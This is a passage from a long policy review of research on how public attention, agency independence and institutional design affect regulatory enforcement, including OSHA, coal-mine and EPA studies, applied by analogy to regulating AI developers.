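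Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Across five policy fields, the number of these changes averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Some of the increase may be due to the unequal periods they compared, since their last "decade" runs for about twelve and a half years and their first for less than seven. The number of changes per year roughly doubled in welfare after its peak in the 1960s, but fell in transport from about 2.2 to 1.8. The count also includes abolished agencies, so we can't tell from it whether enforcement rose.

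The cycle implies that enforcement increases greatly in response to public attention and then falls fairly quickly. But after each round of attention, it settles at a higher level than before, as long as the new institutions survive.

### What makes an event matter

Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can set off the second stage. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that affect a particular place or community and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Such an event may do little harm but reveal the possibility of greater harm. Groups that want change then try to broaden the issue, while those content with the existing rules try to contain it. The response therefore depends on who is already organised when the event happens.

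Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) argues more cautiously that public awareness doesn't always lead to new policy, and that governments learn less reliably from natural disasters than from man-made ones. The second point is mildly encouraging for AI, because AI accidents would be man-made. However, an AI harm might build up slowly, or a developer might know about it for months before anyone else does. It would then lack the suddenness that Birkland's argument requires.

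In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), named after the main US law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, securities law professor John Coffee explains why oversight rises after a crash and wanes as normal business resumes. He calls this pattern the regulatory sine curve. Banks are few, have a lot at stake and keep lobbying, while investors and taxpayers are numerous and mostly have too little at stake individually to organise. Only a crash gives politicians enough reason to overrule the banks. Once markets recover, the banks can press for delays and exemptions from the agencies that still have to write the detailed rules.

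Roberta Romano, another law professor, thinks legislators panicked by a crisis often write bad laws, and that such laws should expire unless a later legislature renews them. Coffee objects that an expiry date would give the industry another chance to defeat the law after the public has stopped watching. They disagree partly about whether a calm legislature would write a better law or no law at all. Both concerns apply to AI. Safety tests go out of date quickly, but developers would face the least opposition if the law were reviewed in a quiet year.

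Coffee expects a strong regulatory response that starts to weaken when business returns to normal. If enforcement followed a true sine curve, it would return to its starting level, but Downs expects each round of public attention to have some lasting effect.

### Disasters that drain the money for policy

Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters*, argue that the very worst climate disasters can lead to a weaker response. In their model, a government seeking re-election divides its resources between current consumption, rebuilding and mitigation (reducing future climate risk). A disaster frightens voters, who overreact to vivid events, so they want more mitigation. But it also destroys output, which makes spending on mitigation more painful just when people want it most.

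In a simplified version of the model, a disaster reduces mitigation when

*γ* × *δ* × *K* > *β* × *α* × *κ* × *θ* × *ψ*

On the left, *δ* is the severity of the damage, *K* is the capital exposed to it, such as buildings and machinery, and *γ* is how quickly the value of an extra euro rises as people get poorer. On the right, *β* is the weight politicians give to the future, *α* is how well mitigation reduces climate risk, and *κ* is how much that risk adds to the chance of a disaster. The last two terms are *θ*, the strength of voters' overreaction, and *ψ*, how much one disaster raises future risk. Severe damage and short-sighted politicians therefore make a cut in mitigation more likely, while effective mitigation and strong overreaction by voters make it less likely.

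The condition is more useful as a list of opposing forces than as a threshold to calculate. The simplified model assumes that the chance of disaster rises linearly with climate risk, so a frightened voter thinks a disaster is more likely but has no direct reason to think an extra euro of mitigation does more to prevent one. The right-hand side of the condition seems to need a further assumption, such as that mitigation does more good when the risk is already high.

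In a longer version of the model, the shortfall can last for a decade, even though voters' fear subsides, because the lost capital keeps reducing income and leaves less money for mitigation each year.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate this with the storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. They compare Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which had far more disasters that year than usual, with twelve other countries. Over the following decade, the four had an average of 0.3 fewer mitigation laws than the others. Concern about global warming rose most where damage was greatest relative to the economy, although the figures for concern and damage cover only some of the countries. The evidence is thin. Finland counts as hard hit because it had two recorded disasters, while Germany, where the storms did extensive damage to forests, is in the comparison group. Galanis and colleagues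 say the comparison illustrates the model but does not prove cause and effect.

The model concerns new climate laws, so it applies to AI enforcement only by analogy. An AI accident might destroy little physical capital but still occupy the few officials who understand the technology. Galanis and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which a crisis takes up so much attention that officials neglect long-term policy even when they have the money for it. If an AI regulator with 40 technical staff assigned 30 of them to a major accident, its routine tests of other models might stop for months. The response to accidents would then grow with their severity up to a point, beyond which it could shrink or even turn negative.

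One proposed remedy is to set money aside before a disaster. For an AI regulator, this could mean a reserve of investigators, or a budget for routine tests that ministers cannot divert.

### Pressure with a permanent place in enforcement

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite want to make public pressure a formal part of enforcement. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argue that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and move to heavier penalties if a firm refuses to cooperate. But an inspector who has dealt amicably with the same firm for years may start to overlook violations. To counter this, they propose tripartism, which gives a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

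Such a group doesn't bear the short-term loss that makes the government relent in the earlier game, so it compares only the expected harms, 6 without punishment and 3 with it. It will go to court if it expects to win and the case costs it less than the difference, 3. The developer foresees this, so it runs the tests.

Firms can capture a public-interest group too, or the group may insist on punishment when persuasion would work better, so Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for its place. That may be difficult with AI, because few groups can afford people who understand the tests, and some of the information would be dangerous if it leaked. Where suitable groups exist, tripartism should raise the baseline level of enforcement and slow its decline, because the groups keep their rights after news coverage stops. They still need members and donors when public attention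 is low.

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) uses US government departments between 1862 and 1928 to show how an agency can build support of its own. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture convinced farmers, reformers and other groups that they could do valuable work that nobody else could do. Politicians then found it politically risky to overrule them. The Interior Department never won the same freedom. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter applied the argument to the Food and Drug Administration, whose reputation grew after one of its reviewers kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market.

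This might help explain why Weingast's model failed for that agency. Doctors and legislators can remember a regulator's successes long after voters stop thinking about them, so the regulator depends less on what voters care about this year. Carpenter's argument implies that each event an agency handles well raises its baseline level of enforcement, and that enforcement decays slowly while the agency's reputation holds. A serious mistake could undo that reputation much faster than the agency built it.

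An agency concerned about its reputation may also choose cases that make it look competent and neglect dangers that few people know about. A new AI regulator would have the further problem of starting with little reputation. If its tests prevented an accident, most people would never hear about it.

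## Statistical comparisons of more and less independent regulators

AI regulators are too new to have long records to compare, but political scientists have compared hundreds of older agencies. They have mostly measured things related to lasting enforcement, such as how well a regulator works or how long it survives, rather than enforcement itself.

### Star ratings for competition authorities

Koop and Hanretty, in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, tested whether regulators with more legal protection do better work. They studied competition authorities, which investigate cartels and review mergers, in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. They left out authorities inside ministries, so their results compare more independent agencies with less independent ones and don't show how either would compare with an ordinary government department.

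Koop and Hanretty measured quality using the one to five stars that the trade publication Global Competition Review gives each authority every year. The publication surveys people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and about one in seven reply. Its staff combine the replies with their own interviews and with figures on budgets, staff and cases. They give credit for taking on politically sensitive targets such as former state monopolies, winning in court, and not settling too many cases informally. Koop and Hanretty preferred these ratings to a count of cases because an authority with many cases may be good at finding cartels or bad at deterring them.

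For independence, they started from Gilardi's questions about agency statutes, but they estimated from the data how much each question should count. In their model,

log-odds of a given answer, or a more independent one = *β* × (*θ* − *α*)

Here *θ* is the agency's overall independence, *α* is how much independence usually goes with that answer, and *β* is how closely answers to the question track answers to the others. For example, a six-year term for board members has a higher *α* than a five-year term. Who controls the budget does not affect the resulting score, and relying on government funding raises it, although many scholars think an independent income matters more than protection from dismissal.

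An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of earning four stars or more. An otherwise similar authority in the top fifth for legal independence had a chance of just over 40%. Broader legal powers, such as the power to start investigations and impose fines, made a difference of similar size. Each made a bigger difference than adding 100 staff, which would have at least doubled the workforce in half of the cases.

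Some regulators were notable exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office rose from four stars to five despite below-average legal independence, while Mexico's new commission had the highest independence score in the sample but only three stars. The ratings were also strongly related to the general effectiveness of a country's government, which may be part of the explanation.

Koop and Hanretty also expected accountability to improve an authority's work. They measured it by duties to politicians, such as sending them annual plans, budgets and reports. An authority in the top fifth for these duties had only about a 12% chance of four stars, compared with 20% for the average authority. But this result lost statistical significance when they gave the questions equal weight or measured staff relative to the size of the economy. They suggest that writing the reports takes up time, or that agencies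 start to anticipate what politicians want to read. These duties are quite different from those Majone favours, which require an agency to explain its decisions to the public and defend them in court.

### Do legal protections keep politicians away?

Legal protection can only help if politicians respect it. Maggetti's earlier study of 16 regulators had found no clear link between formal and actual independence. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, looked again with 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, using the careers of 321 chief executives. They calculated two figures for each agency:

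- vulnerability, the share of changes of government after which the agency's head also changed within six months
- turnover, which is 1 divided by the average number of years a head served

They converted both to a common scale, as *V* and *R*, and defined actual independence as 1 − (*V* + *R*)/2. They reasoned that if the head leaves whenever the government does, the job probably depends on politicians' approval.

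A head can also last a long time by doing as ministers wish, but Hanretty and Koop found no sign of this among the 26 heads who had served for 12 years or more. Eighteen of them had run agencies where no head had ever left within six months of a change of government.

Legal protection helped only modestly. Regulators with one standard deviation more formal independence had about a quarter of a standard deviation more actual independence. The coefficients imply that the same increase in formal independence would reduce vulnerability by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 9%. When the window for the head to leave was nine or twelve months instead of six, the link was no longer statistically significant, even at the 10% level.

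The rule of law mattered far more. Hanretty and Koop illustrate this with the Greek financial markets regulator, whose whole board the government replaced after the 2004 election. To make the regulator as independent in practice as its German counterpart, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-highest legal protection in the sample.

They also checked whether politicians interfere more in fields they consider important, and found no such pattern. But they measured importance by the standing of the ministry connected to each agency. That standing is fairly stable, so we can't infer from this result what happens in the months after an accident.

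These studies can't isolate the effect of removal protection, the subject of this year's US Supreme Court ruling. In Hanretty and Koop's index, a rule against the agency head holding another public office counts more than twice as much as a rule limiting dismissal, so an agency could lose its removal protection with little change in its score.

### Party allies at the top

A government that can't dismiss an agency's head has more reason to appoint an ally. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 people who took top posts at over 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted people as government allies if, for example, they had held office or stood for election for a governing party, or had worked for its politicians.

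Government allies made up 14% of appointees in the least independent fifth of cases, around 20% in the middle three-fifths, and 35% in the most independent fifth. After adjustment for the country, the agency's size and age, and other factors, the predicted chance of appointing an ally rose from 3% at the lowest level of independence to 26% at the highest. The odds of appointing an ally were nearly three times as high for chief executives as for other top posts.

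Countries with a lot of party patronage may write stronger protections to reassure investors, in which case patronage leads to legal independence and not the reverse. But Ennser-Jedenastik found the same pattern when he compared agencies within a country, so this is less likely to be the full explanation.

This finding is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's. Legal protection makes an agency head harder to remove, so the government has more reason to care whom it appoints. Earlier research by Ennser-Jedenastik also found that legal independence protects heads with ties to the opposition, so an ally can stay in the job after the government that appointed them loses power.

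This complicates Majone's argument, because he assumes that governments choose agency heads for their commitment to the agency's cause. A party member may well be committed to it, and Ennser-Jedenastik doesn't assume that allies are incompetent. But if a government that wants little testing of AI models appoints the first agency head, strong legal protection could keep baseline enforcement low for years.

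### When independence makes no difference

The value of independence may also depend on the rest of the political system. *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making* (Jordana and Rosas, 2014) compared banking regulators in 81 countries to see whether independence prevented banking crises. Independence helped prevent them where political power was concentrated, as in presidential systems with weak parliaments, or in countries like Spain where one party often had a majority. It made no difference where power was divided among many bodies, as in the United States.

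*When do autonomous banking regulators promote stability?* gives two reasons why a protected regulator adds little in countries with many veto players, where many bodies must agree before anything changes. First, politicians there already find it hard to make rash decisions. Second, a regulator that nobody can easily abolish may stop trying. The paper argues that this temptation is strongest in these countries because politicians struggle to undo an agency's autonomy even when it performs badly.

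This fits Gilardi's finding that European governments give regulators more independence where there are fewer veto players, which is where Jordana and Rosas would expect independence to help. Jordana and Rosas also think a regulator can be too secure, because some fear of abolition keeps it working, whereas the theory of credible commitment treats the difficulty of abolishing an agency as an advantage.

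More recent research on banking is more favourable to independence in general. Sowerbutts presented evidence from 2,500 banks in 98 countries between 1999 and 2019 that independence has benefits, using a new index that focuses on independence from politicians.

### How long agencies survive

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the American political scientist David Lewis followed 426 US federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 of them, or 59%, had been terminated by the end of 1997. He counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it outright or if its name, location and functions all changed.

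An agency's risk of ending in any given year was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

Small differences in yearly risk add up. Suppose that an agency created by executive action has a 5% chance of ending each year under a president from its founding party. That 5% is an invented figure, but Lewis's estimates then give these chances of surviving for eight years:

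| How the agency began | Founding party's president throughout | Other party's president throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Executive action | 66% | 50% |
| Statute | 82% | 71% |

In this example, an agency with a statute does better under a hostile president than one without a statute does under a friendly president. This matters for AI because governments can set up testing bodies quickly without legislation, and a later government can close them just as quickly.

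Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, concluded that agencies insulated from the president last significantly longer. He looked at five insulating features: creation by statute, exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies, exemption from normal White House budget review, fixed terms for leaders, and rules requiring members from both parties.

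Part of the reason is that some of these features make an agency harder to abolish. Lewis also argues that Congress has less desire to abolish insulated agencies. The views of the typical member of Congress change more slowly than control of the White House, so an agency that the president can't redirect tends to stay closer to what Congress wants. Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume that they stay closer. His data also come from long before this year's ruling, and a fixed term offers less protection if the president can dismiss the person serving it.

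Agency survival is an imperfect measure of lasting enforcement. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four narcotics agencies, which count as four endings in Lewis's data even though drug enforcement became stronger. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining work to a new board. An agency that has lost most of its inspectors, meanwhile, still counts as surviving. If Jordana and Rosas are right about secure regulators, a well-insulated American agency could survive for decades while doing less each year.

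Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being terminated does not simply fall with age. In their model, politicians wait to learn how an agency performs before deciding whether to end it. A new AI regulator might therefore be at greatest risk of termination some years after it opens, when the public attention that helped create it has gone.

Renewed attention would not necessarily help, though. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, which carry out work for government departments, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when media attention was high. Closing a well-known agency gives a new minister something visible to announce. Agencies that met their targets were no less likely to be closed than those that missed them, and the replacements performed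 no better. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection. Executive agencies are closer to ministers than independent regulators are, but the findings are a reason to doubt that publicity protects a good agency.

### The selection problem

Governments that create independent regulators may differ from other governments in ways that also affect enforcement. Suppose there are 20 countries, with invented enforcement scores of 80 in the ten where governments respect rules and 40 in the other ten, and that independence has no effect on the scores. If eight of the rule-respecting governments and two of the others create independent regulators, countries with independent regulators will average 72 and the rest 48. A researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly attribute the 24-point difference to independence.

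The bias can also go the other way. In Hanretty and Koop's data, the simple correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03. The link appears once they adjust for the rule of law and the number of veto players. The likely reason is that countries where politicians already leave regulators alone tend to write weaker protections, perhaps because they see less need for them. If so, a simple comparison hides a real benefit. But the adjusted result depends heavily on measuring the rule of law correctly, and their measure combines 77 indicators, many based on people's perceptions.

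Following the same country before and after a reform reduces this problem. Koop and Hanretty's data include some such reforms. Greece's competition commission was rated two to two and a half stars before a reform in about 2012 increased its legal independence, and three to three and a half afterwards. But the rating of Japan's authority rose from three stars to four and a half without any change in its independence score. A government that reforms a regulator's statute may also have decided to take the regulator's work more seriously, which could raise the rating by itself.

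Lewis's comparison has a similar weakness. Congress may insulate the agencies it cares about most, and those agencies might have survived without insulation because they had powerful supporters.

### From a better agency to lasting enforcement

These studies are mostly about baseline enforcement. They make it plausible that legal independence raises the baseline somewhat, particularly if the regulator also has broad powers, and makes a sudden loss of the whole agency less likely. They don't estimate how much enforcement rises after an accident or how fast the increase fades. Those estimates would require yearly counts of checks and penalties at many regulators, before and after an accident, and a measure of public attention to each one.

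The star ratings come closest to such a series, and they are very stable, with a year-to-year correlation of 0.958. But this figure covers all the authorities together, so it doesn't show whether the more independent ones keep a good rating for longer, especially after a change of government. Testing that would be more useful for AI regulation than another comparison of average quality.

Regulatory failures are also easier for outsiders to see in competition and banking than in AI safety. A company that loses business to a cartel has a reason to complain, and a banking crisis is hard to miss, but skipped tests of an AI model may go unnoticed for years. A survey of an AI regulator's users might not reveal that the regulator had stopped checking for skipped tests, because most of those users would work for the developers, and some might welcome fewer checks.

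Koop and Hanretty expect their main result to hold for other kinds of regulators, but they caution that regulators of a single sector are more exposed to capture than competition authorities. A competition authority deals with the whole economy, so no single industry can easily dominate it. This concern applies strongly to AI because a regulator of frontier AI would deal mainly with a handful of large developers, which also employ many of the people it would want to hire.

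## Natural experiments on publicity, oversight and compliance

In a natural experiment, an accident or rule change affects some firms but not other, similar firms, without a researcher arranging it. If the two groups then behave differently, the accident or rule change is probably the reason. Such studies avoid much of the selection problem in comparisons between agencies. Most of them also measure what firms did rather than how highly lawyers rated the regulator.

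### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, which reached less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of its ten regions. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. The Southeast already had a similar rule, under which OSHA announced a $73,275 fine for a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in April 2009. The local paper ran the story the same day.

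Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 has probably been about as careless as one fined $39,000, but is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA didn't announce the threshold, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below it, and Johnson found no sign of fines bunching on either side. He then counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km, where managers were likely to have seen the story.

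Regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so the calculation takes two steps. The appendix to Johnson's published study gives these figures:

- a fine just over the threshold was 24 percentage points more likely to lead to a press release than one just under it
- neighbours of firms just over the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of firms just under it
- if the releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per inspection

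The estimated fall in violations is 73%, relative to an average of 2.3 among the neighbours of firms just under the threshold. The standard error is large, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%.

Earlier research cited by Johnson found that workplaces have 28% to 48% fewer violations after being inspected. On these estimates, employers improved more after reading about a neighbour's fine than after their own inspection. One press release also reaches many employers, and Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. In the 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson estimated 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 km, and said this was probably too low. The effect was weaker over larger areas, at about 37% for all workplaces within 25 km and 30% within 50 km.

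The evidence on injuries is less convincing. In the 2017 draft, neighbours of firms just over the threshold had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of several workers. But crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only about a quarter, so the 47% could be right only if each release prevented more serious accidents than these neighbours were having to begin with. Publicity may well have reduced injuries, but probably by less than 47%.

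The improvement in compliance did not clearly fade over three years. Neighbours of firms just over the threshold had 0.42 fewer violations in the first six months, 0.70 fewer in the next six, 0.37 fewer in the second year and 0.50 fewer in the third, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. The data are therefore also consistent with an effect that began at 0.50 and halved every two years, which would be about 0.21 in the middle of the third year.

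A first draft, Johnson (2013), *Does Publicizing Enforcement Deter Future Crime*, found that each new release seemed to have less effect the longer the policy had been running. In Johnson's model, managers learn from the first releases that OSHA publicises violators, and they learn less from later ones, but violations stay below the level they would reach without the policy. Later versions replaced the draft's estimates, but it is still useful to distinguish a single announcement, which can lose its news value, from the practice of making announcements, which can continue to deter violations.

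Publicising violations through press releases depends on a standing agency, because an inspector has to visit a workplace, record violations and set a fine before OSHA can issue a release. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines above the threshold for a release, so a government that cut inspections and relied on publicity would soon have very little to publicise.

### Why employers respond to a neighbour's fine

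The releases seem to have worked only where workers could act on them. Within 10 km, one release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection in counties where unions were relatively common, and to no change where they were rare. The effect differed similarly between states that allow unions to collect compulsory fees and "right-to-work" states, which don't. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety because they feared that workers would leave, refuse jobs or demand higher pay. But the threshold made only the publicity close to random, not union strength, and unionised counties differ from others in many ways that could explain the contrast.

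Another explanation is that managers feared OSHA. A story about a large fine might lead them to expect an inspection and to check for the violations their neighbour was fined for. Johnson tested this by separating violations of the standards the fined firm had broken from all other violations. Each kind fell by 0.22 per inspection, which he takes as evidence against this explanation. But the first kind was less common to begin with, so it fell by 25%, while the second fell by 15%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't settle whether managers were thinking of their workers or of the inspectors.

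The effect also depended on local newspapers. Small local papers were more likely to print the releases, and among workplaces 5 to 50 km away the effect was about three times as large where the main paper served few postal districts as where it served many. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association warns that the decline of unions and local news could make such releases less effective. OSHA could then keep issuing the same number each year while employers took less and less notice, and a count of its enforcement activity would show no decay.

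The figure of 210 inspections would not carry over to AI. It is high because an employer may have many similar workplaces nearby, while only twelve AI developers published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. If a release about one of them improved the other eleven as much as OSHA's releases improved their closest neighbours, it would have the same effect as about 17 to 29 inspections. The lesson about workers may carry over better. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but many could easily find another job, so a developer might have good reason to worry about what its researchers read about it.

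### Coal mines after a disaster

OSHA's releases added publicity to inspections that had already taken place, whereas mining disasters bring publicity to many mines that inspectors are treating much as before. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) studied American mines from 2000 to 2014. Five accidents in that period killed at least five people each, and the worst, at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, killed 29. Gowrisankaran and colleagues left out the five mines where the disasters happened and tested whether other mines in the same state changed in the following two years, compared with their own record at other times and with mines elsewhere.

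In the second year after a disaster, the rate of less severe accidents at these mines was 18% lower and the rate of deaths 80% lower. The figure for deaths is doubtful because the death rate had also been unusually low in three of the eight quarters before the disasters, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues advise caution about it. The mines also produced 11% less coal per hour worked. Census data covering four of the disasters suggest that coal companies in the affected states employed over 40% more managers, which fits the idea that they paid for closer supervision.

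Federal inspectors did not visit these mines noticeably more often, or fine them more. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that the mine safety agency would have needed a bigger budget to increase inspections across a whole state, and Congress is slow to approve one. So the mines seem to have become safer without a noticeable increase in enforcement.

The fall in less severe accidents became clear in the third quarter after a disaster and continued through the second year, but Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no effect on accidents after that. Cost may be part of the reason. They estimate that the lost output cost mines $4.84 per hour worked, while the safety gains were worth $1.93. If the true fall in deaths was smaller than 80%, the mines' net loss was even larger.

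Gowrisankaran and colleagues also studied mines where a worker had died, usually in an accident that killed one person. Here inspectors did respond, making 31% more inspections of the mine in the first year. In the second year, the number of less severe accidents at the mine was 14% lower. Severe accidents and deaths showed no clear change. Inspectors were still visiting more often in the second year, but by then fines and recorded violations had fallen most of the way back to normal.

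The reductions in less severe accidents, 18% and 14%, are similar, so the study doesn't establish that attention works better than inspection. The mines near a disaster were also still inspected, since the law requires at least four inspections of every underground mine each year. Their owners may have expected prosecutors and courts to be harsher about the next accident. The head of the company that owned Upper Big Branch faced criminal charges in 2014. The study shows what attention can add when a regulator is already present, which may be much more than it would add on its own.

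### Votes in Congress after environmental disasters

Public alarm might produce a more lasting improvement if it persuaded legislators to pass stricter laws. Between 1973 and 2002, the US House of Representatives voted on 380 bills that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, considered important for the environment. Fifteen of them followed from one of five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Researchers can use these votes to compare each representative's position on the disaster bills with their position on other environmental bills in the same year.

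Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster bills, probably because the most committed environmentalists in Congress responded to disasters by proposing bolder laws than many of their colleagues would support. Sponsors of the disaster bills took the environmental side in 73% of their own votes over the whole period, compared with 57% for sponsors of other environmental bills. Representatives were also more likely to miss votes on the disaster bills, perhaps to avoid offending either their voters or the industry. After Love Canal and Bhopal, however, they were more likely than usual to take the environmental side.

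If a disaster made representatives vote more pro-environment on every environmental bill that year, comparing bills within the year would miss the effect. We can therefore conclude only that a disaster doesn't guarantee a majority for the laws proposed in response to it, not that disasters weaken environmental law.

Attention to the disasters faded quickly. Coverage in the *New York Times* fell to almost nothing within three years. Mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings fell from 52 in the Congress that began in 1979 to three in the one that began in 1987. If the decline was steady, mentions halved about every two years. The lasting effects on regulation varied a great deal. The toxic waste programme that followed Love Canal led to enormous growth in regulatory activity, while nuclear regulation grew relatively little after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

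### A federal review of Florida's fines

A scheduled review, rather than an accident, prompted stricter enforcement of the US Clean Air Act in Florida. States do most of the enforcement under the Act, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews each state at least once every five years. In June 2012, its second review of Florida found that state officials had left several earlier recommendations unaddressed. They had been slow to deal with "high-priority violations", the most serious category, and their fines were too low by national standards. The EPA set a deadline of June 2013 for new procedures, and it could have taken over enforcement in Florida or cut the state's federal funding.

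Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, compared Florida's factories with factories in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, and then with similar factories across the country. Florida's compliance rate rose to about 97% within a year. The improvement was 0.4 percentage points relative to the neighbouring states and 2.2 points relative to the matched factories. The overall change was small because most factories were already complying.

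Compliance improved much more among past offenders. Compared with the neighbouring states, noncompliance fell by 43% among factories with only ordinary violations in their past, and by 31% among those with high-priority violations. Blundell also finds that emissions of harmful pollutants from all Florida's factories fell by roughly 31%. That drop is surprisingly large given the small change in overall compliance, unless a few offenders produced much of the pollution or many factories cut their emissions further than the rules required. Additional data suggest that compliance was still better in 2017, about five years after the review.

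The evidence linking the improvement to fines is weak. Average fines for the most serious offenders were higher in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, but compliance had improved before the increase began. Fines fell in other states, but the difference between their trend and Florida's is not statistically significant. Blundell thinks fines rose late because they take a long time to impose, and factories may have expected them. One company with a plant in Florida wrote in its 2013 annual report that air rules were becoming "increasingly stringent", at about the time the plant received a fine four times as large as an earlier one. Only Florida had this review, so anything else that changed there in 2012 could explain part of the effect.

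Blundell explains the response with a model of what he calls dynamic enforcement, in which a factory's record affects how the regulator treats it later. An ordinary factory faces a chance *P*₁ of inspection and a fine *F*₁ if it is breaking the rules. A factory on the priority list faces a higher chance *P*₂ and a higher fine *F*₂, and it leaves the list if it passes an inspection. When an inspector catches an ordinary factory, the violation puts it on the list with probability *u*. The factory values each period at *δ* times the one before. The most that a listed factory would pay to comply for one period is then:

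*P*₂*F*₂ + *δP*₂(*P*₂*F*₂ − *P*₁*F*₁) / (1 − *δ*(1 − *uP*₁))

The first term is the fine it expects this period. The second is the value of the chance to get off the list.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary factory has a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 5, while a listed one has a 50% chance and a fine of 20. Let *u* be 0.5 and *δ* be 0.9. A listed factory that breaks the rules this period expects to lose 10 in fines, but it would pay up to about 31 to comply. Modest fines can therefore deter violations worth far more to a firm than the expected fine, as long as the firm cares about its future record.

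In the model, firms also have less reason to obey a regulator now if they expect enforcement to end later, even if the regulator still has all its powers and inspectors. If the factory thinks there is a 20% chance each period that enforcement will end for good, *δ* in effect falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the most it would pay drops from about 31 to 19. An AI developer that expects the next government to abolish its regulator likewise has less reason to care about its record.

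Blundell's tests give this explanation some support. Factories that probably found compliance more expensive tended to improve more, as the model predicts, but some tests showed no clear difference. He notes that higher expected fines could also explain part of his results.

### Comparing attention with institutions

| What changed | Baseline | Response | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA publicised a fine | Yearly inspections reach under 1% of workplaces | 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within 5 km | None visible in three years, but the estimates are imprecise |
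| A coal disaster in the same state | At least four inspections of each mine a year | 18% fewer less severe accidents in the second year, with no extra inspections | No lasting effect on accidents after two years |
| A death at a coal mine | The same | 31% more inspections, then 14% fewer less severe accidents | Extra visits continue into the second year, but fines fall back |
| Five environmental disasters | Votes on other environmental bills | Bolder bills, with less support from each member | Hearings on Three Mile Island fell from 52 to 3 in eight years |
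| The EPA's review of Florida | Fines too low by national standards | 31% to 43% less noncompliance among past offenders | Improvement continues into 2017 |

The coal disasters come closest to isolating the effect of public attention, because attention rose sharply while inspections stayed about the same. The Florida review comes closest to doing so for institutional oversight, assuming few people outside the industry followed a federal report on air pollution fines. The effect in Florida seems to have lasted longer, as one would expect if public attention fades while the institution remains. But the cases involve different industries and outcomes, and the Florida result comes from a single state.

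The OSHA study shows the effect of publicity only where enforcement is already present, because inspectors had visited the firms on both sides of the threshold and imposed nearly equal fines. When a local newspaper closes, the coverage disappears but the inspectors stay, so researchers can test the effect of losing publicity. A death at a mine can't be used to separate publicity from enforcement, because the shock, the local attention and the extra inspectors all arrive together. The votes in Congress can't be used for this either, since they don't measure enforcement.

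None of these studies tests whether formal independence helps. OSHA and the mine safety agency are part of the Department of Labor, and the president can dismiss their heads and the head of the EPA at will. The studies show that a standing agency can keep up pressure on firms for at least several years even if its head lacks protection from dismissal. In Florida, another public body that answered to different politicians and could withhold money corrected a lax regulator.

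This year's Supreme Court ruling on removal protection could provide a better test. If inspections and penalties fall over the next few years at the agencies that lost this protection, relative to agencies such as OSHA that never had it, the loss will be a likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because some commissions may have become more cautious before the ruling, expecting to lose their protection.

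## Case histories: enforcement after disasters and changes of government

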